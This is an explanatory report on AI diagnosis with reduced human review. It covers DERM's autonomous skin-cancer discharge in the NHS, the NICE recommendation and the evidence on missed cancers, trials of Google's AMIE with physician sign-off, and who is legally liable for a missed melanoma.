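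Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) quotes the main objections. The Association argued that studies had overestimated AI's accuracy because their settings did not reflect ordinary practice, in which dermatologists see more than 2,000 skin diseases. It said a consultant dermatologist still had to confirm every benign result. It also said the law required a consultant or a member of the consultant's team to see each urgent referral, in person or remotely, which left "no legal remit" for AI to act alone. The Association wanted trusts to invest in teledermatology instead.

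The company replied that it had taken legal advice and knew of no such law. It also argued that software built to separate cancers from harmless lesions does not need to name 2,000 diseases. That argument is reasonable for most patients, but NICE's *Safety considerations* warns that these tools could miss rare skin cancers because developers have not tested them on every type.

The company reported, as evidence of accuracy, that the latest version of DERM had detected all 161 cancers in a recent period at Birmingham and all 62 in West Suffolk. In the same reply, it said it had introduced second readers to reassure hospitals and intended to remove them over the coming year. Without second readers, a service would lose its main way of finding cancers the software missed, so its reported sensitivity could rise even if the software did not improve.

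The Association's weakest argument was that referrals had risen at the listed trusts. DERM usually assesses patients after a GP has referred them, so it is very unlikely to have caused the rise, and two of the five trusts had used only the company's human dermatologists.

The dispute soon extended to the human readers. According to Skin Analytics' *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023), the Association wrote again to say that any doctor diagnosing these patients must belong to the hospital's own skin cancer team, which the company's second readers usually did not. Skin Analytics pointed out that the rule came from 2006 guidance that NICE's own experts had called outdated.

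DERM's regulatory status has since changed. In 2022 it was a Class IIa medical device, meaning an independent body had reviewed its clinical evidence, and Skin Analytics already considered that classification enough for autonomous use. DERM now has a European Class III mark, the highest category, which also covers pacemakers. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes this as authorisation to make decisions on skin cancer without oversight. Certification allows the company to sell DERM for that purpose but does not establish that patients do as well without a second reader.

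### How NICE changed its recommendation

NICE's committee first recommended more research. In published comments on the draft guidance, NHS England asked for conditional use while hospitals collected data, arguing that only automated AI could reduce the time specialists spend on first assessments. A co-author of the London trial doubted that anyone could afford a study large enough to prove equal sensitivity, or that running one would be ethical. The British Association of Dermatologists objected that nobody had shown what the AI adds to a well-established teledermatology service.

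After complaints about the process, a resolution panel examined whether the committee had followed NICE's rules for early assessments. Under those rules, the committee should consider users' views, the likely benefits and risks, and whether safeguards could make a technology safe to use while evidence is collected. The panel decided that the committee had not followed the rules and would have recommended DERM if it had. NICE published a conditional recommendation on 1 May 2025, numbered HTE24 and now listed as HTG746.

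The panel ruled on procedure, but its summary also made the accuracy evidence sound stronger. The committee had agreed that there was "no evidence to suggest" that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but had also noted that neither of the two comparative studies tested for equivalence. According to NICE, the panel listed as a benefit that DERM "would not miss more cancers". The committee's wording allows for a real difference that the studies were too small to detect. With only 67 cancers, the London trial could not rule out a gap of several percentage points.

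The other comparative study tested DERM against dermatologists who saw patients in person. DERM caught 96.0% of cancers and the dermatologists caught 93.8%, but DERM cleared only 45.0% of the non-cancers, while the dermatologists cleared 77.4%. A hospital that replaced clinic visits with DERM alone would therefore send many more people without cancer for further assessment.

### What must a hospital do first?

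NICE's *Recommendations* allow hospitals to use DERM within teledermatology services for three years, provided the company arranges to collect the missing evidence. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company does not.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says patients should give informed consent before DERM analyses their images. It says hospitals should consider starting with a second read, and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Patients with black or brown skin should have a second read throughout the three years.

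NHS England does not define local confidence by a number of cases or a maximum rate of missed cancers, and a single hospital would struggle to apply such a limit. Suppose a hospital checks its first 500 benign results. If the AI misses one cancer per 220 cleared lesions and the reader catches three in five of these, as in the earlier example, the reader should find one or two. If the AI were missing twice as many, the reader should find about three, but would still have about a one in four chance of finding one or none. A trial period of this size therefore cannot show that the AI is safe on its own, though it can show whether staff take good photographs and exclude the right lesions, which is how Skin Analytics describes its purpose.

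Hospitals also have some freedom over the safeguards. Skin Analytics notes that NICE's measures are guidance, which each hospital can consider locally. One trust in rural East Anglia stopped its second reads in September 2024, before NICE had published its recommendation. A clinician there told NICE that the trust knew of four missed cancers in almost 9,000 cases: an early melanoma, two squamous cell carcinomas and a basal cell carcinoma.

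### Why patients with darker skin keep the second read

Skin cancer is rare in people with black or brown skin, so DERM's accuracy for them is hard to measure. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, according to NICE. The company's recent data show no missed cancers among patients with the two darkest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun. How reassuring this is depends on how many cancers there were to miss. When a test misses none, a rough upper limit (at 95% confidence) for its true miss rate is:

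highest plausible miss rate = 3 / number of cancers tested

If DERM caught all 30 cancers in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in ten. To lower that upper limit to one in 100, it would have to catch 300 cancers in a row. The Birmingham and West Suffolk study had only one cancer in this group.

The existing data also leave out lesions on the palms and soles, which carry a higher risk of cancer and are more common in people from Black and Asian groups. DERM cannot assess these lesions, so they normally go straight to a dermatologist.

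Keeping the second read for patients with Fitzpatrick skin types 5 and 6 costs little. The company's platform can automatically send them to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them, which Skin Analytics says usually affects 2% to 4% of patients. At £17 per read, that is at most £6,800 for 10,000 referrals. However, patients with type 4 skin can still be discharged without a human check, even though there is little data on them because most of the evidence comes from types 1 to 3. Clinical experts advised NICE that studies should measure skin colour with an instrument instead of using the Fitzpatrick scale.

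A human reader may also be less reliable for these patients, as dermatologists were in Groh and colleagues' experiment. The second read probably offers some protection, but nobody has measured how much.

Skin Analytics argues that caution also harms Black and Asian patients, because doctors more often place those with serious skin cancers on non-urgent lists, where they may wait up to 12 months. This is a good reason not to withhold DERM from them, but they can have a second read as well.

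### 8,391 patients on an autonomous pathway

The main evidence on working without a human check comes from a study that Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented at a European dermatology congress in autumn 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that 8,391 patients went through the autonomous pathway at two hospital sites, and that 86% consented to a decision by the AI alone.

| Share of patients | Site 1 | Site 2 |
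|---|---|---|
| AI proposed discharge | 37% | 32% |
| AI discharged after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Remote dermatologist discharged | 24% | 25% |

If patients who refused an autonomous decision were excluded, they could account for most of the gap between the first two rows, because 86% of 37% is about 32%.

The AI discharged far fewer people than in the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, where it cleared 66%. That example assumed DERM could assess every lesion and would clear 70% of the harmless ones. According to NICE, about a quarter of lesions are not eligible, and the company's economic model assumes DERM clears only 42% of non-cancers. With those figures, the AI would discharge about 30% of all referrals, which is also NHS England's estimate.

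Thomas and colleagues estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time, a 62% gain in capacity. But they compared the pathway with seeing every patient in person, so the figure includes time saved by using photographs as well as time saved by removing the human check. The AI discharged roughly 2,350 people. A dermatologist who spent ten minutes reviewing each of them remotely, and another ten minutes on the 40% a cautious reader might recall, would have needed about 550 hours. By this rough estimate, four-fifths of the saving would remain if a dermatologist reviewed every discharge, before counting any extra clinic visits and biopsies.

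The study also found fewer routine follow-up appointments than with standard teledermatology (12% of patients against 27%) and fewer biopsies than with in-person care (26% to 29% against 43%). Fewer biopsies are good for patients only if the lesions that were not biopsied are harmless.

HealthDay reports that false negatives were rare and that the researchers identified no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". This is weak reassurance, because a cancer missed by an autonomous service is usually discovered only when the patient returns. If 6% of the 8,391 patients had cancer and DERM caught 95% of those cases, it would have labelled about 25 patients' cancers benign and sent about 20 of those patients home. At the 97% sensitivity in the company's data, it would have sent about 12 home. Many of these cancers might not cause noticeable problems for a year or more. L'Oréal's skincare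 brand La Roche-Posay partly funded the study.

### The South East rollout

Autonomous discharge was spreading by the time of the study. *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, 2025) announced one such service in July of that year. In October 2026, NHS England's South East region said it would introduce DERM at all 18 of its trusts, which serve 9 million people. Skin Analytics calls this the largest use of autonomous medical AI in the history of the NHS.

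The company's announcement cites modelling in which up to a third of urgent referrals leave the urgent pathway before a first outpatient appointment. This would free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 half-hour appointments. If the trusts would otherwise have reviewed these patients remotely in ten minutes each, the gain would be about a third as large. The estimate therefore depends on how much teledermatology the region would use without DERM, as the Association argued in its comments to NICE.

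The British Association of Dermatologists has since become more open to the idea. Its statement *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025) asks for clearer regulation, more diverse data and better staff training. Rubeta Matin, who chairs the Association's AI group, said dermatologists were "keen to see if it can safely triage" patients who do not need an appointment. The statement neither repeats the earlier demand that a consultant confirm every benign result nor endorses letting AI discharge patients on its own.

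### Could dermatologists use the time better?

Supporters of removing the human check point out that waiting also harms patients. According to NHS England, about 120,000 people on the urgent pathway waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis or an all-clear in 2023/24. England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 vacancies, according to a 2021 national report. Skin Analytics told NICE that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas is on a non-urgent pathway, where the backlog had reached 441,000 patients.

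Care without AI also misses cancers. A clinician at a trust that had used DERM on more than 12,000 patients told NICE that DERM had missed six cancers in about two and a half years. Over the latest eight months, the trust had noted 18 missed or delayed cancer diagnoses on its other pathways. The clinician called the count of 18 anecdotal and did not say how many patients those pathways had seen, so the two counts do not give comparable rates.

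Whether dropping the second read helps patients overall depends on how dermatologists use the time it frees. Skin Analytics estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000. If DERM can assess three-quarters of the lesions and a second read raises sensitivity from 95% to 98%, dropping it would mean missing about 14 more cancers. The trust would find at least that many in the 900 freed appointments if at least one in 64 of the patients seen in them had cancer.

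The non-urgent queue may well contain that many. NICE's English-style referral figures for the whole UK imply about 43,000 cancers a year among urgent dermatology referrals. If the remaining third of all cases is on non-urgent pathways, about 22,000 of the 480,000 non-urgent referrals would be cancers, or one in 22. The 900 appointments would then reach about 40 people with cancer, nearly three times as many as the second read would have found.

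This calculation is rough, and it favours removal in two ways. First, most of the 40 would eventually have been diagnosed, so they only gain time, whereas the 14 have been told by letter that their lesion is benign and might wait longer for a diagnosis than they would have in a queue. Second, some patients with cancers outside the urgent pathway may be in other clinics, where extra dermatology appointments would not reach them.

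The larger doubt is whether the 900 appointments would be available for new patients. DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two precancerous ones, so it cannot identify a suspicious patch as psoriasis. Someone discharged from the urgent pathway with an undiagnosed skin disease may join the non-urgent queue. NICE's committee therefore found it unclear whether DERM would free up dermatologists' time overall.

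The lack of a full-body check is an argument against remote assessment in general, since a human reader also sees only photographs. The patient's history is a stronger reason to keep the reader. Without a reader, a patient who has had melanoma before may be sent home without anyone considering that history.

### What do patients want?

The lay members of NICE's committee preferred that a dermatologist examine suspicious lesions in person. They worried about using AI without a professional's review, and expected that some people discharged by AI alone would distrust the result and go back to their GP. NHS England responded that patients' feelings matter, but that laypeople's mistaken perceptions should not determine which technologies the NHS offers.

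It also told NICE that 99.95% of patients at one trust had consented to autonomous assessment, compared with 86% in the later study. Neither figure shows that patients prefer to do without a doctor, because those who refuse usually join a waiting list. One person who commented on the draft would choose DERM within a week over a dermatologist in six weeks solely because of the wait. Informed consent also takes time. A clinician running a DERM trial reported that many patients arrived without fully understanding the service, despite good leaflets.

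Earlier surveys showing patient satisfaction are also an unreliable guide to whether patients would accept AI without human review. Evaluators interviewed 21 patients at four sites and found them largely optimistic about AI, but staff had generally told patients that a dermatologist would also look at their images. For some, this was an important reason to accept the AI.

Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the human check in a randomised trial, *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*. They asked 879 Dutch adults to imagine using a phone app to check a mole, and randomly assigned them to a story in which they were either worried about the mole or merely curious. Each participant then saw four results in random order: a high-risk and a low-risk result from AI alone, and the same two from AI supervised by a remote dermatologist.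 After each result, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 and chose what they would do next.

Average trust was 77 with the dermatologist and 66 without. Participants were also more likely to say they would follow the advice when a dermatologist was involved (the odds were 1.7 times as high). High-risk results matter less for the English debate, because a dermatologist reviews those patients anyway. Combining the worried and curious groups gives these responses to a low-risk result:

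| Next step after a low-risk result | AI alone | AI and dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| Make an appointment the same day or within a week | 298 (34%) | 249 (28%) |
| Make an appointment when convenient | 183 (21%) | 129 (15%) |
| Watch the mole, or do nothing further | 398 (45%) | 501 (57%) |

The lay members' prediction was right, but the dermatologist's check only modestly reduced the number of people likely to seek care quickly. If 3,000 discharged patients behaved like these participants, about 1,020 would promptly contact their GP after a result from AI alone, compared with 850 if a dermatologist had checked it. Removing the check would add about 170 GP appointments, but most of the demand would exist either way.

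Swain and colleagues classify an early appointment after a low-risk result as "neglect" of the advice. This makes sense for a health service trying to avoid needless visits, but in an autonomous service these visits also reveal cancers the AI missed. The trial groups people who would watch the mole with those who would do nothing, although only the first group would be likely to notice a change. A dermatologist's approval could therefore reduce appointments while making patients more likely to believe a wrong all-clear.

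The participants, whose average age was 62, were responding to an imaginary mole. They came from a hospital's patient panel, whose members tend to be more engaged with healthcare than the general public. They also saw results with and without the dermatologist, which may have encouraged them to compare the two. The trial cannot test the lay members' preference for face-to-face care because no group saw advice from a dermatologist alone or imagined an appointment in person. Its results do fit with an earlier study of real app users in the Netherlands, which Swain and colleagues cite. In that study, people who received low-risk results had twice as many insurance claims for benign skin lesions, though app users may have been more worried to begin with.

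### Which facts would decide it?

To decide whether to remove the check, the NHS needs to know how many cancers each kind of service has missed after at least a year of follow-up, and how advanced those cancers were when found. It also needs to know whether waits get shorter for all dermatology patients, including non-urgent ones. Removal is justified if autonomous services miss few additional dangerous cancers and other patients are diagnosed sooner. If the time saved is spent on patients who have only been moved from one queue to another, a second read is worth keeping even though it finds few cancers.

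Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes a study designed to answer many of these questions. NHS England commissioned the study, and university and NHS researchers will analyse the results independently of Skin Analytics. They plan to use the records of at least 200,000 adults, half of them on DERM pathways, at up to 16 trusts. The study will compare autonomous DERM, DERM used for triage, teledermatology without AI, and direct referral to a specialist, so it can address the Association's question about what DERM adds to ordinary teledermatology.

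The study should have enough patients to measure overall safety. If 6% of 100,000 patients on DERM pathways have cancer, a sensitivity of 95% would mean 300 missed cancers and 98% would mean 120. The researchers could easily detect that difference, provided the missed cancers eventually appear in the records they use. But the study does not assign patients to pathways at random, and trusts differ in staffing, patients and waiting times, so some differences in results may not be caused by the pathways themselves.

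Even this study may be too small to measure DERM's miss rate reliably in darker skin. If 0.5% of the 6,000 cancers on DERM pathways are in Black and Asian patients, there would be only about 30 such cancers, split between two ways of using the software. DERM could detect all 30 and still have a true miss rate of one in ten.

The researchers were still setting up the study when the South East rollout began. NICE's three-year evidence period ends in 2028, and the government expects in its ten-year health plan that AI triage will be standard practice in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, subject to NICE's approval. As more trusts adopt DERM, the researchers will have fewer hospitals without it for comparison.

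## How does human review work in remote services other than skin?

How well a clinician can check an AI's work remotely depends on how much of the original evidence they can see. An eye specialist who checks an AI's grading of a retinal photograph can look at the same photograph. A doctor in a virtual urgent care clinic can question the patient again. A doctor who signs off an interview conducted by an AI may have only the transcript and the AI's summary. In a simulated test of this arrangement, doctors' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in 4 of 60 cases and made it worse in 13.

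### The same photograph

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if untreated. Screening programmes photograph the retina to find the damage while doctors can still treat it. Thailand's Ministry of Public Health set up a national programme in 2013 that initially aimed to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes in each of 13 health regions.

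Thailand had few eye specialists for its patients with diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports about 4.5 million such patients and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists. Half of the specialists worked in Bangkok, while most of the patients lived at least 100 km from a provincial hospital.

In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on the use of AI in this programme, where retinal specialists over-read its results. An over-reader checks the AI's grade against the photograph, much as a dermatologist does in a second read. The specialist can grade the image from scratch, so using the AI first doesn't limit what they see unless the service sends them only some of the cases.

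Standard screening photographs show only the central retina, so neither the AI nor the specialist can see damage outside the frame. Poor images are also common where field workers use handheld cameras without dilating the pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of gradable images under these conditions. But a specialist can see that a photograph is blurred and ask for another.

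Over-reading every image would still take a lot of specialist time. Screening 60% of 4.5 million people once would produce 2.7 million cases, or 13,500 for each of the 200 retinal specialists. At an assumed one minute per case, each specialist would need 225 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

Much of the other retinal research compares AI with people working separately. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2020) compared deep learning with human graders in Thailand. In New Zealand, Vaghefi, Yang and colleagues (2022) recruited 900 patients for *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy*, and three senior specialists graded the images independently. These comparisons can show which cases the AI gets wrong, but not how many of its errors a specialist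 would correct after seeing its grade.

### A doctor who can ask again

Cedars-Sinai Connect is a virtual clinic in the United States that uses AI from K Health. Patients describe their problem in an app and answer an average of 25 questions from the AI in about five minutes. The AI combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks the possible diagnoses, and suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. The patient then has a video visit with a clinician, who can read the AI's suggestions and a summary of the symptoms.

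*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 of these visits from June and July 2024. The patients had respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, which the researchers chose because the AI had been accurate on them before. They excluded 133 visits, 21% of those with complete records, in which the AI did not give its usual advice because it could not determine with confidence whether the patient needed emergency care. These two choices mean the study covers cases that suited the AI.

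The physician's final decision matched the AI's first recommendation in 262 visits (56.8%). This was a strict test, because the diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all had to agree. Four experienced physicians then rated all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 agreements. Weighted to represent all 461 visits, their ratings were:

| Rating | AI's recommendation | Physician's decision |
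|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The adjudicators rated the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in the rest. They knew which recommendation came from the AI. K Health funded the study, and its employees helped with the adjudication. The scale may also have favoured the AI, because an "optimal" rating required following clinical guidelines, and K Health had built guideline rules into the software. Urinary complaints made up a fifth of the visits but accounted for about two-thirds of the AI's net advantage. In these visits, a typical physician error was treating a recurrent infection without ordering a urine test.

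Nobody knows whether the physicians had read the advice, because they had to scroll down to see it and the study did not record who did. ConsultantLive quotes Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author, calling this the study's "major uncertainty". Physicians who disagreed with the advice may have considered and rejected it, or may never have seen it. The study therefore cannot give the adoption and keeping rates that the earlier experiments measured.

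Physicians' decisions were rated inadequate or potentially harmful in about 21% of visits. In nearly three-quarters of those, the AI had made an acceptable suggestion further down the page, so scrolling could have made a difference. The AI's advice was rated inadequate or potentially harmful in about 14% of visits, and the physician's decision was acceptable in about 60% of those. Physicians therefore stopped many of the AI's errors from reaching patients, possibly without knowing that the AI had made them.

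That 60% is much higher than the 22% of AI errors on which the lung pathologists gave a correct diagnosis. The two figures use different standards, since a physician can choose an acceptable treatment without naming the exact disease. But the urgent care physicians also had new evidence. Zeltzer and colleagues list the adjudicators' reasons for 111 visits where the ratings differed and the AI, the physician or both had made a serious mistake. In about seven, the physician did better because the patient's story had changed or was inconsistent, for example when someone mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection only during the video call. In about five, the AI's diagnosis was wrong, and the adjudicators' examples include eye and mouth conditions that the physician could see on camera.

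The AI still determines what the physician reads first and which questions the patient has already answered. The physician can repeat any of those questions, but repeating all 25 would take up much of a visit that averages about 18 minutes.

When clinicians can see an AI's suggestions, their agreement with it is weak evidence that either is right. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its top suggestion 60.9% of the time. This agreement may reflect the AI's accuracy or its list's influence on the clinicians.

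### Signing off the AI's draft

Google designed a version of its conversational system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) for a service in which the doctor might never speak to the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE interviews the patient by text, starting with broad questions. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks more questions to choose between them. A separate AI agent checks each reply before it is sent and rewrites any that give the patient an individual diagnosis or recommendation.

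At the end of the conversation, AMIE summarises it and asks the patient to correct any mistakes. It then writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician later views the transcript, note and draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

To test this, actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. More experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the outcome.

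| Result | AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The table doesn't show which of the three groups is best at clinical work, because the people had no training in this unusual task and physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses with a patient as they go along. Raters thought that even AMIE had given some individual advice in 6 of the 60 interviews, though they weren't certain about any of them. It suggested that one patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

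Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a case from either human group, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. Doctors don't usually consult by typing, so the time saved compared with a phone or video visit could be different.

The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read, most often the treatment plan. But their edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. The independent raters also thought the reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 26 scenarios.

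Several things could explain this. AMIE's diagnoses were usually good already, so a change was more likely to make them worse. The reviewers had no training in the task. Some edits, such as shortening the note or adding safety advice, served purposes the ratings may not have measured. The raters may also have been wrong in some cases. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. Their main alternative to approving the message was to request another consultation, so they could not settle a doubt with a quick question.

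### What a missing question looks like

In one AMIE case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore listed an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by comparing the note with the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected such errors, and that the human interviewers misremembered details at least as often.

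If AMIE had never asked about the pain and the patient had not mentioned it, the note and the transcript would agree, but both would leave out the pain. To notice, the reviewer would have to think of the question AMIE didn't ask. A dermatologist whose software mislabels a melanoma is better placed to catch the error, because the melanoma is still in the photograph.

Silence in a note is therefore ambiguous. Suppose that a share s of patients with some complaint have a dangerous symptom, that the AI asks about it in a share q of interviews, and that patients answer truthfully but never raise it themselves. If the note lists only the symptoms that patients confirm, then:

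chance of the symptom when the note is silent = s(1 − q) / [s(1 − q) + (1 − s)]

If s is 10% (an invented figure) and q is 64.2% (AMIE's coverage of warning signs), a patient whose summary doesn't mention a warning sign has a 3.8% chance of having it, or about 1 in 26. If the AI always asked, the chance would be zero. A reviewer who reads the whole transcript can see whether the AI asked, and if it didn't, the chance is still 10%. A reviewer who reads only the summary saves time but can't tell whether the AI asked.

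The AI's leading diagnosis also affects which answers reach the reviewer. If that diagnosis is acid reflux for a patient with chest pain, its questions may cover heavy meals, lying down and antacids, but not whether the pain comes on when climbing stairs, which could point to the heart. Even if every answer is true, the note will make reflux look convincing. A physician who treats those answers as independent support for the diagnosis makes the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one shadow twice.

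An interview can go wrong even when the AI asks good questions. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* discusses a study in which chatbots did well on their own but did not improve outcomes when people used them, partly because users gave incomplete information. The *Editor's Pick* calls this a communication gap rather than a knowledge gap. A reviewer cannot tell from a short, confident answer that the patient misunderstood the question.

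Medical records can introduce errors too. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies*, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested nine language models on health myths from social media and on real hospital discharge summaries with one fake recommendation added. Several models treated the false statements as real medical guidance. If an AI carried such an error into its summary, the reviewer would have to open the original record, and might still need to ask the hospital whether it was right.

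### A hundred patients in Boston

AMIE has since interviewed real patients, under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited people with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a text interview up to five days before their visit, and 98 of them then saw their clinician. *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026.

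This version of AMIE told patients what they might have without waiting for approval, and suggested that they raise it at their appointment. A physician watched each conversation live by screen sharing, could interrupt it, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript and a summary. Both the physician and the clinician could question the patient as part of their checks.

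The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the published study recorded one hallucination and five cases in which a supervisor clarified a clinical point. The earlier preprint describes AMIE telling a patient that a past operation had not happened yet. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, and the study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. The result is encouraging for similar patients under similar supervision, but it can't show that AMIE would be safe without it.

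The second check was less reliable. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but in 16 of those they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand, which leaves 44 surveys from clinicians who had. Staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system.

Clinicians found the material helpful in 33 of those 44 visits. In interviews, they said it let them spend less time gathering information and more time verifying what the patient had already said. Clinicians who had not read it missed this benefit, but they took a history without knowing AMIE's conclusions, which may have made their check more independent. The patient still knew AMIE's suggestions, however, and could repeat them. One clinician thought a patient had become more anxious after AMIE mentioned lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

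AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56%. Three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output chose the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks after the visit. But no test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and the clinicians who wrote those records could have read AMIE's list. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect AMIE's influence on the records.

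Brodeur and colleagues also analysed how AMIE's reasoning changed during each conversation. Further questions improved its diagnoses in the interviews that ended with a correct answer but not in those that ended with a wrong one, while its confidence rose in both. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a long transcript and a confident conclusion as evidence that the interview was leading to the right diagnosis.

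AI interviews can also expose errors people make when taking histories. Two other patients had to leave the study when the chat revealed that they wanted help with a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit. A physician relying on the booking record would have started with the wrong complaint.

In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger randomised trial with the American provider Included Health, subject to ethics approval. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* has since described the trial as ongoing. It will compare Google's AI with standard practice for real patients in virtual care, but its announced design does not compare different forms of human review.

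In August 2026, Google also announced a version of AMIE that holds video consultations instead of text interviews (Palepu, 2026). It interprets video and sound and guides patients through a physical examination, but so far Google has tested it only in simulated consultations. If a service kept the recordings, a reviewer could look for a rash or listen to a cough instead of relying on the AI's description, though watching a consultation takes longer than reading a summary.

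## Who is legally answerable when a diagnosis is missed?

If an English NHS service misses a melanoma, the patient would normally sue the hospital trust, whether the mistake came from a doctor, the AI or both. In the United States, the claim would usually name the doctor and the doctor's employer. In the European Union, a directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to sue the software's manufacturer as well. The patient's position is weakest when the AI discharged them without human review, because a negligence claim depends on showing that someone was careless, and it may be that no one was.

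### One melanoma, three versions

Suppose a GP refers a woman with a growing mole, a healthcare assistant photographs it, and she receives an all-clear. A year later, a surgeon removes a melanoma that has spread to her lymph nodes. The all-clear could have come about in three ways:

- Agreed discharge: the AI labelled the mole benign, and a remote dermatologist who saw the label agreed.
- Override: the AI labelled the mole melanoma, but the dermatologist judged it harmless and discharged her.
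- Autonomous discharge: the AI labelled the mole benign, and the hospital sent the letter without a clinician looking at the images.

To win damages for negligence, a patient must prove that someone owed her a duty of care, that they breached it by falling below the required standard, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. In England, the standard comes from the 1957 case of Bolam, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Since the 1997 case of Bolitho, however, a judge can reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis. In the United States, state law governs malpractice, and a jury usually decides after hearing expert witnesses. Each EU country has its own rules on negligence.

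A missed melanoma is not proof of negligence. Even the experienced teledermatologists in the London trial missed 3% of cancers. If experts agree that the photograph looked like an ordinary mole, the dermatologist met the standard of care despite getting the diagnosis wrong.

The table shows what the patient would try to prove against each possible defendant.

| Defendant | Agreed discharge | Override | Autonomous discharge |
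|---|---|---|---|
| GP | Late referral, or poor advice if she came back | Same | Same |
| Image taker | Wrong mole, poor picture, or a lesion the AI should not assess | Unlikely, since the AI flagged the mole | Same as for an agreed discharge |
| Remote dermatologist | A competent reader would have seen the danger | A competent reader would have acted on the image and the warning | Not involved |
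| Hospital or telemedicine company | Its staff were negligent, or it ran the service badly | Same | It chose, set up or monitored the AI carelessly |
| Manufacturer | The software was defective or carelessly designed | Little, since the AI was right | The software was defective or carelessly designed |

The GP did the right thing by referring her. The GP's greater legal risk comes later, if she returns to say the mole is still growing and the GP reassures her because of the hospital's letter. That would be a new decision, and she could sue over it separately.

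### Why the hospital usually pays

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the healthcare assistant photographed the wrong mole, the patient would sue the trust. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against NHS hospitals, would normally pay from a fund that trusts contribute to. American hospitals are also liable for their employees, but many doctors there are independent contractors, so the patient may have to sue the doctor separately.

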